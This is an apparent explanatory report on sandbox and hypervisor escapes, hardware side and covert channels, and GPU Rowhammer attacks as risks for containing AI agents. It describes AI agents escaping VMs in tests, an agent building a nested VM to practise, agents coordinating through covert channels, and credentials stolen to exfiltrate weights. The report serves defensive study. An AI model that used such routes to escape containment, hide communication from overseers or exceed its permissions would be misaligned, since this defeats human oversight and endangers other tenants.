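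AWS said on 15 October that Lambda, EC2 (its virtual machine service) and Fargate (its container service) were unaffected and that their customers didn't need to act. EC2 was probably unaffected because its Nitro cards keep guests' packets out of the host's kernel. Lambda uses Firecracker, so its hosts presumably differed from the researchers' in some other way, such as their settings or an earlier patch.

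Vercel runs its sandboxes on physical machines rented from EC2, but it was affected because it chooses and maintains the host kernel itself. One company can therefore be exposed while another running microVMs on the same provider's hardware is safe.

The kernel's networking developers accepted a fix on 8 October, and it reached the main version of Linux on 14 October, according to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*. Gerke notes that Michael Tsirkin, the developer responsible, calls the fix an additional safeguard and that a fuller check of what guests send is still to come. Cybernews found no confirmed attack using the flaw.

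### Cheaper discovery

Yibelo's team says it found PwnEscape in three days and spent less than $700 on model fees, about a seventieth of the bounty. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, inside its own experimental research program. According to Clubic, people directed the investigation, tested the hypotheses and confirmed the results. The $700 doesn't include their pay or the cost of building the program, and a team that found nothing in three days would probably not have announced it.

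*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a test in which a model got much less help. An engineer asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model with specialised security abilities, to escape from an ordinary VM that used QEMU and KVM. The engineer counts three escapes, though the first attempt, which used Januscape, crashed the host after about an hour without completing one. No full exploit for Januscape was public. After a system update, the agent escaped through flaws that other people had already reported or fixed but that were still unpatched in that version of Linux. The engineer then installed the newest QEMU by hand, and the agent found several unknown flaws and escaped again.

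The host was easier to attack than a well-run cloud server because it ran an old version of Debian Linux and the engineer had turned off its protections against processor flaws. The agent also attacked Firecracker, where it crashed the machine but didn't escape. This supports AWS's decision to simulate so few devices, but only weakly, because it was a single run and the engineer thought the agent might have escaped with more time.

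Firecracker has also had flaws. In January, AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) disclosed a flaw in the jailer that could let someone overwrite files on the host. A later flaw, CVE-2026-5747, affected only operators who had turned on an optional way of connecting devices. AWS (2026) thanks Anthropic for reporting it.

Other evidence suggests that AI models are still unreliable attackers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found low success rates against widely used, current systems, and reports that the previous model, GPT-5.5, had already identified the most severe flaws in the evaluation. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol is better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but its claim is consistent with the PwnEscape case, where people did some of the work. The claim is less consistent with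 the Trail of Bits test, although that test used the specialised model.

Cheaper searches for flaws should eventually help defenders greatly, because they can examine their code before releasing it and each fix protects everyone who installs it. An AI system from the security company XBOW found a kernel flaw in code that human reviewers had largely ignored, and Linux's developers fixed it in July. Vercel argues that defenders currently have the "first-mover advantage" but won't keep it forever. Krell expects many more 10- or 15-year-old flaws to appear over the next 12 to 18 months as automated searches reach neglected code.

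In the short term, attackers may gain more, because fixing flaws hasn't sped up as much as finding them. PwnEscape took three days to find and several weeks to fix. Information about a flaw can also leak before it is fixed. Adel Ka, a security specialist at Perplexity AI, says his team rediscovered the flaw in under two hours after seeing a screenshot of the bounty, with a one-word hint about the component involved. A published fix reveals far more, because it shows which lines of code were wrong. The fix for Januscape was in the public source code for 17 days before the announcement on 6 July.

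The bounties compete with what a criminal or an intelligence agency would pay. One engineer claimed that PwnEscape would have fetched $1 million on the black market, though he gave no evidence. Vercel's technology chief, Malte Ubl, suggested a common fund to pay bounties for flaws that affect the whole industry. This seems sensible, since Vercel paid for a discovery that also protected many other companies.

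An agent trying to escape on its own would have a harder time than a research team with its own laboratory. The Trail of Bits agent worked for around twelve hours at a stretch, and the engineer had to restart the machine by hand when attempts crashed it. On a cloud host, repeated crashes would disrupt other tenants and should attract attention quickly. But an agent with its own copy of the software could practise without being noticed. When Vercel tested its sandbox with an open-weight model, the model didn't escape, but it built a VM inside the sandbox to test its approaches. Trail of Bits recommends limiting how long an agent can run, starting each job in a clean environment, monitoring the agent, and restricting its access to networks and credentials.

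### Who patches first

The French hosting company OVHcloud had tens of thousands of hosts running about a million VMs when Januscape became public. OVHcloud's *Patchcampagne voor CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape)* describes how it repaired all of them in a week. The company received the alert on 7 July, the day after the announcement. It added the fix to its own kernels so that it wouldn't have to wait for official packages. It didn't patch the kernels while they were running, because allowing that would have weakened their security. Turning off nested virtualisation would have blocked the attack, but OVHcloud couldn't tell which customers depended on it.

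A small operator has fewer choices. By 6 July, Debian had released the Januscape fix for its newer versions but not its older ones, and SUSE was still testing its updates. A hosting firm with a few servers on an older version of Debian could turn off the affected feature, build its own kernel or wait. Fixes for PwnEscape also arrived at different times. Amazon Linux, Debian and Proxmox had fixed packages by the end of October, while Ubuntu and SUSE were still working on some of theirs. The hosting company Netcup began restarting its servers to install the fix, while its competitor Hetzner used a temporary filter.

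Larger companies may also hear about vulnerabilities first. Desde Linux's *PwnEscape* reports that the discoverers credit Vercel with identifying other affected providers and warning them while it coordinated the disclosure. A business running two servers of its own would have found out with everyone else, and might then have updated the wrong software. *CVE-2026-99999*, from ITLDC, another hosting company, warns that updating the control panel for a set of VMs doesn't necessarily replace the kernel underneath it.

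Even a fully updated machine can lack security fixes. The Trail of Bits engineer had installed every update that Debian offered, but the machine still had a networking library with a known flaw. It also lacked a kernel fix, which Debian hadn't carried over to the older version because nobody had labelled it as a security fix. An AI system that can read through thousands of old changes is well suited to finding such gaps.

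Central patching covers only what the provider operates. For one group of kernel flaws in May 2026, AWS (2026) promised to update Fargate in every region by 25 May, but customers who ran Amazon Linux on their own VMs had to install the update themselves. By contrast, tenants could do nothing about PwnEscape, which only the host's operator could fix.

The evidence favours large providers, but it probably makes them look slightly better than they are. OVHcloud wrote its own account, and companies that are slow to install patches don't usually publicise it.

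### The odds of a hostile neighbour

The risk from co-location depends partly on how many tenants there are. Suppose that a host has n tenants and that each is hostile with probability p. "Hostile" here could mean a criminal, or a customer whose agent has started attacking things. A given neighbour is harmless with probability 1 − p, so all n − 1 neighbours are harmless with probability (1 − p)^(n − 1). The chance of at least one hostile neighbour is therefore:

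1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1)

With 100 tenants and p = 0.001, this is about 9%. The values of p below are only illustrations:

| Tenants on the host | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.4% | 63% |
| 300 | 2.9% | 26% | 95% |

The bottom row is plausible. OVHcloud says that a crash of one host for its cheapest virtual servers would take down hundreds of customers' machines.

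The formula assumes that tenants are hostile independently of one another, but one attacker can rent fifty VMs, and a faulty agent may be running in hundreds of sandboxes at once. If all 99 neighbours belonged to a single customer, the chance of any being hostile would fall from 9% to 0.1%, but if one were hostile, all 99 would be. An attacker can also keep renting and returning machines until one lands on a useful host. Neighbours change over time, and with p = 0.001, a VM that has 1,000 different neighbours over its lifetime has a 63% chance of having at least one that is hostile.

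A hostile neighbour needs an exploitable flaw in the kernel or hypervisor, and most of the time it won't have one. But if a provider runs the same kernel on all its hosts, a new flaw exposes every host at once until the provider patches them, so fast patching matters more on a large shared platform.

Renting a dedicated host keeps the provider's other customers off the machine, but it doesn't remove the kernel or hypervisor flaw, and the network, storage and control plane are still shared. A customer that rents the machine without a hypervisor and installs its own also takes over the patching from the provider. A dedicated host can still have many tenants. Vercel, for example, rents whole machines from AWS and runs its own customers' workloads side by side on them.

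### An agent on a private Mac

An agent on a personal computer doesn't share the machine with strangers, but its user's files may be on it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran in a Linux VM on the user's Mac. On 23 July 2026 the security company Accomplish AI disclosed that the agent could escape the VM's restrictions and read files across the Mac, including keys and cloud credentials. The company estimated that about 500,000 people had been exposed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. TechRadar reports that one of the company's researchers told reporters a single short message was enough to cause the escape and no permission request appeared.

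The hypervisor worked as designed. The first failure was in the guest's kernel, which was outdated and had a flaw that let the agent gain root inside the VM. Linux's developers had fixed that flaw in mid-June. The second failure was in how Anthropic had connected the VM to the Mac. The VM could write to the Mac's file system far beyond the folder the user had chosen to share, and only the agent's lack of root had kept it out of the rest. Even a perfect hypervisor would have allowed this access, because it had been set up deliberately.

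According to Techzine, Anthropic classified the report as "informative" and released no specific patch, but the latest version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default. This moves the agent away from the keys and private documents on the user's Mac. It should also make patching easier, since Anthropic can replace an old kernel on its own service without waiting for half a million people to update. But an agent that broke out of its VM there could gain access to a machine that also runs other people's work.

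## Leaks through shared processors and memory

An agent that never breaks out of its VM can still affect other VMs on the same server, because they share hardware. The hypervisor divides up memory addresses and processor time, but it doesn't fully divide the processor's caches and buffers or the memory chips.

Caches are the best-known example. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Each core (one of the processor's independent computing units) usually has two caches of its own, called L1 and L2, and a group of cores shares a larger one, called L3 or the last-level cache. When one VM fills a shared cache, it pushes out another VM's data, and the other VM's next read of that data takes longer. By timing its own reads, a VM can detect when another VM is busy and sometimes which parts of the cache that VM uses, though it cannot read the data the other VM loaded.

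Branch predictors leak data in a different way. When a program reaches a fork, the branch predictor guesses which way it will go, and the processor carries on along that path. This is called speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in the cache, where timing can reveal it. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks in which one program influences the guesses made for another, so that the processor fetches secret data.

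Main memory stores bits as tiny electric charges arranged in rows. Reading one row many times in quick succession can disturb the charges in the next row until a bit flips. This effect, called Rowhammer, changes data instead of revealing it. If the flipped bit is in one of the tables that control access to memory, a program may gain access to memory that isn't its own. Most published demonstrations have been on researchers' own machines.

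Tenants also compete for the connection to memory, the disks and the network. This contention slows programs down, and the delays carry information too.

### Side channels and covert channels

A side channel is an unintended leak of a program's data through timing or some other physical effect. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* gives the example of a program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so a slower refusal means that more of the guess was right.

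A covert channel is a hidden route between two cooperating programs. One program might use the cache heavily to send a 1 and stay idle to send a 0, while the other times its own reads. Covert channels are easier to make reliable than side channels, because the sender can repeat the message and both programs can use an error-correcting code.

Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues began this field with *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (2009). They did not consider covert channels a major threat to most customers, because two cooperating programs can normally communicate over the network. They made an exception for sandboxes that forbid communication, and many arrangements for AI agents fall under that exception. A company might give one agent confidential files but no internet access, and another agent internet access but no files. It might also use one copy of a model to check another's work. Both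 arrangements fail if the agents can exchange messages that nobody else can read.

To signal each other through shared hardware, the agents would have to run programs in their sandboxes. A log of every command would record such a program starting but not the message it sent, so a reviewer would have to recognise that an odd-looking program was sending signals. The agents would also have to agree on how to encode their messages. Two copies of the same model might arrive at the same encoding independently, though this is speculation.

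### The 2009 study of Amazon EC2

Ristenpart and colleagues investigated whether a stranger could get a VM onto the same host as a chosen target, using EC2 as ordinary customers. By renting VMs of every type in every zone, they worked out how EC2's internal network addresses related to a VM's type and location, and which addresses belonged to the same host. They checked their method by trying to send a five-bit message, encoded in hard disk delays, between pairs of VMs that seemed to share a host. The message arrived intact in 60 of 62 attempts.

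They then tried two ways of finding targets. The simpler was to keep renting VMs and check which hosts they ran on. Over 18 days, 1,785 VMs ran on only 78 hosts, but those hosts also held 141 of the 1,686 public web servers on the target list, or 8.4%.

EC2 tended to put new VMs on the same small group of machines. This made random searching inefficient, but it helped an attacker who acted soon after a target started. In each of 30 trials, the researchers started one target VM of their own and, about five minutes later, 20 VMs from another account. At least one of the 20 shared the target's host in 12 trials (40%), at a cost of a few dollars. In a longer experiment, waiting two days made no real difference. The researchers believed that attempts failed when the target's host was full.

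A VM on the same host as its target could learn only fairly crude things about it. On live EC2 machines, the researchers could tell when a neighbouring web server was busy and roughly how many requests it was receiving. On a similar machine in their laboratory, they could time a user's keystrokes, missing about 5% of them, and such timings can help in guessing a password. They stole no encryption keys. Their best covert channel, through the cache, carried 0.2 bits per second.

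AWS replied on 17 September 2009 in a bulletin that Purdue University reproduces. AWS said it was introducing safeguards against this kind of mapping, but called the side-channel attacks hypothetical and said the laboratory set-up didn't match EC2. That objection was reasonable for the keystroke test, but the measurements of web traffic came from EC2 itself.

The researchers recommended letting customers pay for hosts that no other customer can use, and AWS now offers this. AWS says that VMs with a fixed allocation of processor time keep the same cores for as long as they run, whereas in 2009 several VMs could take turns on one core.

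These changes didn't end co-location attacks. *Bit of a Close Talker* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers identified individual hosts behind Google Cloud Run, a serverless service, and got their own programs onto those hosts. It also presents a general strategy for getting a program onto a target's host in serverless clouds, and a way for providers to assign programs to hosts that makes this harder.

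### L1TF Reloaded on Google Cloud and AWS

*Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, showed that a speculative-execution attack can work in a real cloud. Many people had thought for years that such attacks were too fragile for this. The team disclosed the attack publicly in August 2025.

The attack builds on L1TF, a flaw disclosed in 2018 in Intel processors up to the Coffee Lake generation. L1TF let a VM speculatively read anything in its core's L1 cache, including data from other VMs. Providers responded by clearing the cache before a VM ran and by letting only VMs that trusted each other use a core at the same time. But a core can run two streams of instructions at once, so the hypervisor may be running in one while a VM runs in the other. In the attack, a VM caused the hypervisor to fetch another VM's data into the cache, where L1TF exposed it.

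The researchers tested this on whole hosts that they rented from Google and AWS with permission, so no other customer was at risk. Both companies confirmed that their shared hosts use the same hardware and software. The attack leaked about one byte per second. On Google Cloud, about half of the bytes were wrong at that speed, but the attack repeated its readings and recovered a web server's private key in 25 of 28 runs. A successful run took 14.2 hours on average. When they added VMs that kept the caches, disks and network busy, all ten further runs succeeded in about the same time. VUSec, the team's research group, says that the attack could also reveal which other customers were on the host and what programs they ran.

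On AWS the same attack read some of the host's data but nothing from other VMs, because AWS keeps most of its tenants' memory out of the hypervisor's address space. Saidi told AWS's customers in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that they didn't need to do anything.

Google paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud bounty programme had given. Both companies installed a patch that removed the hypervisor code the attack relied on. Google had searched for similar code in 2020 and missed this instance, so it also adopted address space isolation, which keeps sensitive data out of the hypervisor's reach except when it is needed. Hertogh and colleagues describe the overhead of such measures as low but give no figure. Stopping L1TF completely would mean replacing the processors or turning off the second stage of address lookup, which they consider too expensive.

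Nobody outside the companies knows how many affected processors remain in use. Four of AWS's 10 general-purpose Intel-based machine types and 4 of Google's 20 could be running on them.

### VMScape and the flaws of 2026

VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in September 2025, affects newer hardware. They found that the branch predictors in all of AMD's Zen processors, including the latest, Zen 5, can't distinguish the host's code from a guest's (quoted in Openwall, 2025). Intel's Coffee Lake processors are also vulnerable. Earlier fixes protected the host's kernel but not separate programs such as QEMU, so a hostile VM could read QEMU's memory by influencing the processor's branch predictions while QEMU ran.

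OODA Loop's *VMScape* reports that, in tests with KVM and QEMU, researchers leaked data at 32 bytes per second and extracted a disk encryption key in about 18 minutes. Each VM normally has its own QEMU process, so VMScape doesn't directly expose a neighbour's memory, but the QEMU process can hold the provider's secrets.

Linux's developers fixed VMScape by clearing the branch predictor after an exit from the VM, before QEMU runs again. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* says the fix typically slows performance by about 1%. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) says that existing protections can deal with the problem and that Intel's engineers were helping Linux's developers apply them. Providers that use KVM have to install the fix on their own hosts.

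Two attacks from 2026 cross the boundary between a program and the kernel of the machine it runs on. They matter more for containers, which share the host's kernel, than for VMs, though neither team is reported to have attacked one container from another.

In August, Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT disclosed TONTOU, an attack that exploits the brief gap between a processor cleaning its branch predictor and next using it. Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack* reports that the full attack, on an AMD Zen 2 processor, read about five bytes per second and obtained the file of password hashes in five of ten attempts. The researchers also triggered the wrong branch predictions it relies on in AMD Zen 4 and two generations of Intel processors. AMD released a kernel patch. Intel paid a bounty but planned no further protection because it thought a real attack would depend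 on too many conditions.

Branch Target Reuse, from September, is much faster. It affects compilers that produce machine code while a program is running. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* reports a leak rate of up to 5.7 kilobytes per second on recent Intel processors. Linux's developers and Oracle released protections. Clearing the branch predictor would probably also work, but it would slow the machine down.

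In November, Google Cloud warned of three more flaws, in AMD's Turin server processors, that could leak data between programs inside one VM. According to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026), customers have to update their VM's operating system, then stop and restart the VM.

### What providers can do

The most effective defence inside a shared host is to give each tenant its own cores. AWS says that its customers never use a core at the same time and, with one exception among its older machine types, never share an L1 or L2 cache. Its cheaper "burstable" VMs can take turns on a core, so at each switch the hypervisor clears what the previous VM left behind. AWS claims that its design rules out leaks that depend on sharing cores or these caches. This is plausible for leaks directly between tenants, but the L1TF work shows that the hypervisor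 also has to be considered, because the attack worked even though Google allowed only VMs that trusted each other to share a core.

Tenants on separate cores can still share the L3 (last-level) cache. AWS acknowledges that some VM sizes share parts of it, though not at the same time, and says customers can avoid this by working out which sizes fill a whole section of the processor. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (2026) lists a study by Zhao and colleagues (2024), who concluded from their own research that last-level cache attacks are feasible in modern public clouds. Some processors can partition the L3 cache, reserving a portion for each tenant. This stops tenants from pushing out each other's data, but it leaves each with less cache, and they still compete for the connection to memory.

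Rowhammer needs different protection. Servers normally use error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits with each piece of data. The usual kind can repair one flipped bit in a piece of data and detect two, but may miss three or more. The machine also logs repairs, so a burst of repairs can alert the provider. Memory chips can also protect data by refreshing the rows next to one that a program reads unusually often.

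Ristenpart and colleagues considered a dedicated host the only unconditional defence against leaks between customers' VMs, because no one can be sure they have found every side channel. They calculated that a customer using dedicated hosts should never have to pay for more than one machine's worth of unused space for each type of VM.

A dedicated host doesn't help when a company wants to keep two of its own agents apart, and it may put them on the same machine. The provider's barriers only separate VMs, so two agents in containers inside one VM can share cores and every level of cache. If agents mustn't communicate, it is much safer to run them on different physical machines.

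Limiting a sandbox's lifetime is cheaper. In the Google Cloud tests, the steps after the initial search took more than three hours on average, so an attack from a VM that was deleted every hour would rarely have finished. A short lifetime is much less effective against a covert channel, which can send a brief message in minutes or seconds.

### How much can leak in a given time

The time a leak takes is the amount of data divided by the rate:

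time = data ÷ rate

A 256-bit encryption key takes about a quarter of a second to leak at 1 kilobit per second. One terabyte of model weights is 8 trillion bits, which would take about 93 days to leak even at 1 megabit per second, a rate a thousand times faster.

The table applies the same formula to the measured rates. It assumes an unbroken leak with no errors.

| Channel | 256-bit key | Message of 1,000 characters | 1 TB of weights |
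|---|---|---|---|
| EC2 covert channel, 2009 (0.2 bits per second) | 21 minutes | 11 hours | 1.3 million years |
| L1TF Reloaded (1 byte per second) | 32 seconds | 17 minutes | 32,000 years |
| VMScape (32 bytes per second) | 1 second | 31 seconds | 990 years |
| Branch Target Reuse (5.7 kilobytes per second) | 0.006 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 5.6 years |
| Illustration: 1 megabit per second | 0.0003 seconds | 0.008 seconds | 93 days |

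These are minimum times for side channels, because an attacker first has to find the secret. VMScape could read 32 bytes, the size of a 256-bit key, in a second, but the demonstration took 18 minutes. In the Google Cloud attack, reading the web server's key took only about 3% of the total time. The formula describes covert channels better, because cooperating programs don't have to search for a secret.

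An attacker could also run many leaks at once. A thousand channels as fast as VMScape could in theory move a terabyte in about a year, but each would need its own VM on a host that held part of the weights. Small models are easier to steal. A 10-gigabyte model would take about three weeks at the speed of Branch Target Reuse.

### What these leaks endanger

These leaks do the most damage to efforts to contain an agent's actions. A stolen key or password could let an agent use services that its permissions forbid, and a covert channel could let two agents coordinate when their operator believes they are separate. Either would require transferring only a few hundred or a few thousand bits.

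A large model's weights are fairly safe from being copied out directly through a processor leak because they are so big, although GPUs and model servers have leaks of their own. The greater worry is that an agent could use a leak to get the password to the store where the weights are kept, then copy them over the ordinary network, which is millions of times faster. Protection for the weights therefore shouldn't depend on a single password, and a limit on outgoing traffic would still help after a password had leaked.

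These leaks have little effect on a copy of a model that is already running elsewhere. Such a copy might steal credentials from other tenants on its host and use them to rent more machines, but it would first have to find a host with useful credentials.

No AI incident made public so far appears to have involved a side channel or covert channel between tenants. The agents that exchanged unauthorised messages in 2026 used shared services, which was far easier. In these studies, researchers measured leaks only on their own VMs or laboratory machines. There is also little sign that criminals use such leaks. OffSeq's *VMScape attack*, a republished article by the security company Kaspersky, reports no known use of VMScape outside research.

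The lack of field evidence is only weakly reassuring, because these attacks leave few traces. Hertogh and colleagues worked on AWS's and Google's production machines for several months, and both companies told them that no monitoring system had detected their work. Since 2018, Google had been running monitoring meant to catch some kinds of L1TF attack.

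## Sharing GPUs and AI model servers

While a model is running, its GPUs' memory holds its weights and parts of its users' conversations. Another tenant on the same GPU is therefore much closer to this data than a neighbour on an ordinary server would be. Customers can also share a model by sending prompts to the same inference server, without running any code on its GPUs.

### How providers divide a GPU

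A GPU has thousands of small computing units, several caches and its own memory. Its driver runs in the kernel of the host or of a VM and controls which program may use which part of that memory. Firmware on the card starts the GPU and manages its resources.

The simplest arrangement gives the whole GPU to one tenant at a time. The hypervisor connects the card directly to the tenant's VM, and the VM's own driver controls it. The next tenant gets the same memory and firmware, so the provider has to clear the memory and check the firmware between tenants.

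Time-slicing lets several programs take turns on a GPU. According to AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS*, it needs only software and works on every type of NVIDIA machine that AWS rents out. Each program has its own address space, so it can't normally read another program's data. But NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* says time-slicing provides no memory or fault isolation, so one program can use up memory the others need, and a fault in one can affect the rest.

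The Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs up to 48 programs on a GPU at once. NVIDIA (2025) describes it as a tool for cooperating programs, though some operators use it for unrelated ones. MPS protects each program's memory, but the programs share the caches and the connection to memory, and an error in one can crash the others. A newer MPS option splits each GPU in NVIDIA's B200 and B300 systems into two devices, but NVIDIA notes that it doesn't strictly isolate their memory.

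Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU's hardware into as many as seven partitions. Each has its own computing units, memory, memory controllers and section of the L2 cache. The smallest partition of a 40 GB A100 gets 5 GB of memory and a seventh of the computing units. NVIDIA advertises each partition as "fully isolated", but researchers have found that the partitions still share some hardware.

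A virtual GPU (vGPU) lets tenants in separate VMs share a physical GPU. Each VM has its own driver, and the VMs take turns on the GPU. NVIDIA says that an IOMMU protects the VMs. This hardware limits what a device can reach in the host's memory. A provider can combine vGPUs with MIG so that each VM gets its own partition of the GPU.

| Method | GPU memory | GPU cache | Driver | Firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
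| Whole GPU in a VM | One tenant at a time | One tenant at a time | The tenant's own | Stays on the card between tenants |
| Time-slicing | One pool, separate address spaces | Shared | Shared by containers on one kernel | Shared |
| MPS | One pool, separate address spaces | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| MIG | Separate sections | Separate L2 sections, but a shared address-translation cache | Shared by containers, separate for VMs with vGPUs | Shared |
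| vGPU without MIG | Separate address spaces | Shared | One in each VM, plus the provider's software on the host | Shared |

### Who shares a GPU

Large training runs usually take whole machines or whole clusters. They keep the processors busy and constantly send results between GPUs over direct links, which don't work in MIG mode.

Some small inference jobs occupy an entire GPU but use only a fraction of its memory. NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* gives speech models as an example. In its test of a voice system, MIG, which isolates jobs more strongly than time-slicing, handled about 1 request per second per GPU, compared with about 0.76 for time-slicing.

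There seem to be no public figures on how common each arrangement is. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says that time-sharing between users is common in cloud AI services but gives no numbers. Much of the sharing is probably within a single company. AWS's time-slicing instructions, for instance, are for customers who want to run several of their own programs on a rented GPU. Strangers are more likely to share a GPU in services that accept anyone's container and charge only for the time it runs.

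An agent can attack another program on a GPU only if it can run its own code there. Most agents' commands need only an ordinary processor, and a model can't run code on the GPU that computes its replies. Agents that do machine-learning research are an exception because they need GPUs to train and test models. Letting such an agent share a GPU with a server that holds valuable weights would be unwise.

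### What one tenant can learn about another

GPUs have sometimes failed to clear their memory between programs. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that a program on a shared GPU could read data that another user's program had left in local memory, a small working area close to the computing units. The attacker could recover a chatbot's replies from this data and needed only ordinary access to the GPU. Earlier researchers had found similar leaks on NVIDIA cards, including some between virtualised environments. The fix is simple in principle, since the driver or firmware only has to erase the memory before another program can use it.

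Leaks through timing are harder to remove. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studied NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a main processor and a GPU so that the GPU can use the main processor's memory directly. The hardware counts how often the GPU uses each area of that memory, and the driver moves busy areas into the GPU's own memory. The paper found that MIG partitions share the counters, and that they also share the driver when the tenants are in containers. One tenant's activity can therefore delay another's or change whether the other tenant's data moves.

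Two cooperating programs in different partitions could exchange about 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. A program could also identify which language model its neighbour was running with roughly 90% accuracy, and estimate the length of a prompt to within about five tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes) on average. It could also learn something about a neighbour that was using only the main processor.

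NVIDIA told the researchers that it didn't consider this a security issue, because the leak was coarse and untrusted tenants don't share the links between GPUs. The researchers replied that their attack doesn't need a shared link. NVIDIA's point about coarseness is fair for the side channel, since a model's name and the length of a prompt are seldom very sensitive, but much weaker for the covert channel. At 8,500 bits per second, two agents could exchange a 1,000-character message in about a second, though a terabyte of weights would take 30 years. Giving each tenant a separate driver would remove one of the two leaks, but NVIDIA's vGPUs don't support the GH200's type of main processor. Operators worried about such messages therefore have to keep the two tenants on different machines.

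The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) cites work showing a similar problem elsewhere in MIG. Partitions shared a cache of address translations, which two programs could use as a covert channel. MIG still keeps ordinary programs from reading each other's memory or slowing each other down, and it is clearly better than time-slicing for tenants who don't trust one another.

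Even a tenant with a whole GPU may share its links to other GPUs in the server with other tenants. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) demonstrated side channels and covert channels between GPUs in one machine, and *NVBleed* (2025) reported five attacks through two generations of NVIDIA's NVLink connections, including one between VMs. A provider can prevent this sharing by renting each group of linked GPUs to a single customer, as NVIDIA says happens when tenants are untrusted. *Spy in the GPU-box* also suggests monitoring traffic on the links, because fast covert channels produce unusual patterns.

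### Errors in a neighbour's memory

Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory, also works on some GPUs. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) first showed this on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. The attack caused eight bit flips across the four sections of memory tested. The card's error correction was off, and an attack on another customer would also require both customers' data to be in the same section, which can happen when they time-share a card.

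In five image-recognition models, a single flipped bit reduced accuracy by 56% to 80%. The models stored each weight as a 16-bit number, part of which is an exponent that sets the number's size. Flipping the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a small weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655.

This sabotage doesn't let an attacker read anything. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same group, went much further by using flipped bits to change the GPU's page tables. These tables record the memory each program may use, and NVIDIA's driver stores them in the GPU's own memory. The change gave an ordinary program on an A6000 access to all of the card's memory. The researchers copied encryption keys and a language model's weights from other programs. They also changed a single instruction in a library that models rely on, which reduced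 the accuracy of models from as much as 80% to zero.

This is a more serious problem for containment than the slow leaks between processors. A program that can read GPU memory directly doesn't need the password to the store where the weights are kept, and it doesn't have to extract them a few bytes at a time. But it would still need a way to send them out of the data centre. It would also get only what was on that card, and a large model is spread over many cards.

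The attack could spread to the host because the driver there trusted data that the GPU could change. The IOMMU didn't prevent this, since the driver had given the GPU legitimate access to that data. Google paid the team $600, compared with $250,000 for Januscape, so it presumably saw little danger to its own cloud. Two other teams also took over hosts from GPUs in 2026, but only with the IOMMU off, which is the default on many machines, according to Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*.

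NVIDIA advised turning on error correction. That stopped all these attacks, but it uses about 6% of the card's memory and can slow the card by up to 10%. GPUBreach found two cloud providers that left error correction off by default on A6000 and A4000 cards.

Error correction is no longer enough protection on some cards. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a way to cause so many bit flips that two or three sometimes occur in the same small block of data, which is more than the cards can repair. The counts below were measured with error correction off.

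| Attack | Cards | Bit flips per GB | Takeover of the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | A6000 | 16 | Not shown |
| GPUBreach (2026) | A6000 | 45 | Yes, even with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | A6000 | 758 | Yes, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor (2026) | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 73,000 to 378,000 | Yes, on the A6000, even with error correction on |

With error correction on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error per hour. Each error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. The researchers calculate that if a reset takes 18 minutes, an attacker could keep the card out of use for about five and a half hours a day.

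Some of the errors also gave an ordinary program full control of the host. When two bits flipped, the card detected the error but kept running for about 10 milliseconds, long enough for the attack to succeed on a host with its IOMMU off. In a block with three flipped bits, the error correction changed a fourth bit and reported a successful repair. The attack then worked even with the IOMMU on, but the researchers found only one such error on the A6000, compared with 94 detectable ones. Preparing the attack took them about four days.

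The GPUThor team had the A6000 to itself, so it did not show one cloud customer attacking another. The Next Web reports that the takeover worked on all four cards with error correction on, but the paper demonstrates it only on the A6000. The team saw no bit flips on several other cards, including the A10, L4, L40 and A30. No one has publicly shown Rowhammer flips on the high-bandwidth memory of the server GPUs that train and run the largest models. The team warns that these GPUs could be vulnerable if someone found a way to flip enough bits, because they use similar error correction.

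No software update fully fixes the problem. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, summarises NVIDIA's guidance from August, which is to use error correction and the IOMMU together, watch for bursts of memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each GPU. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* notes that NVIDIA's newer Hopper and Blackwell cards automatically turn on any error correction built into their memory chips. The researchers advise against sharing a card between untrusted tenants and want better protection built into future GPU memory.

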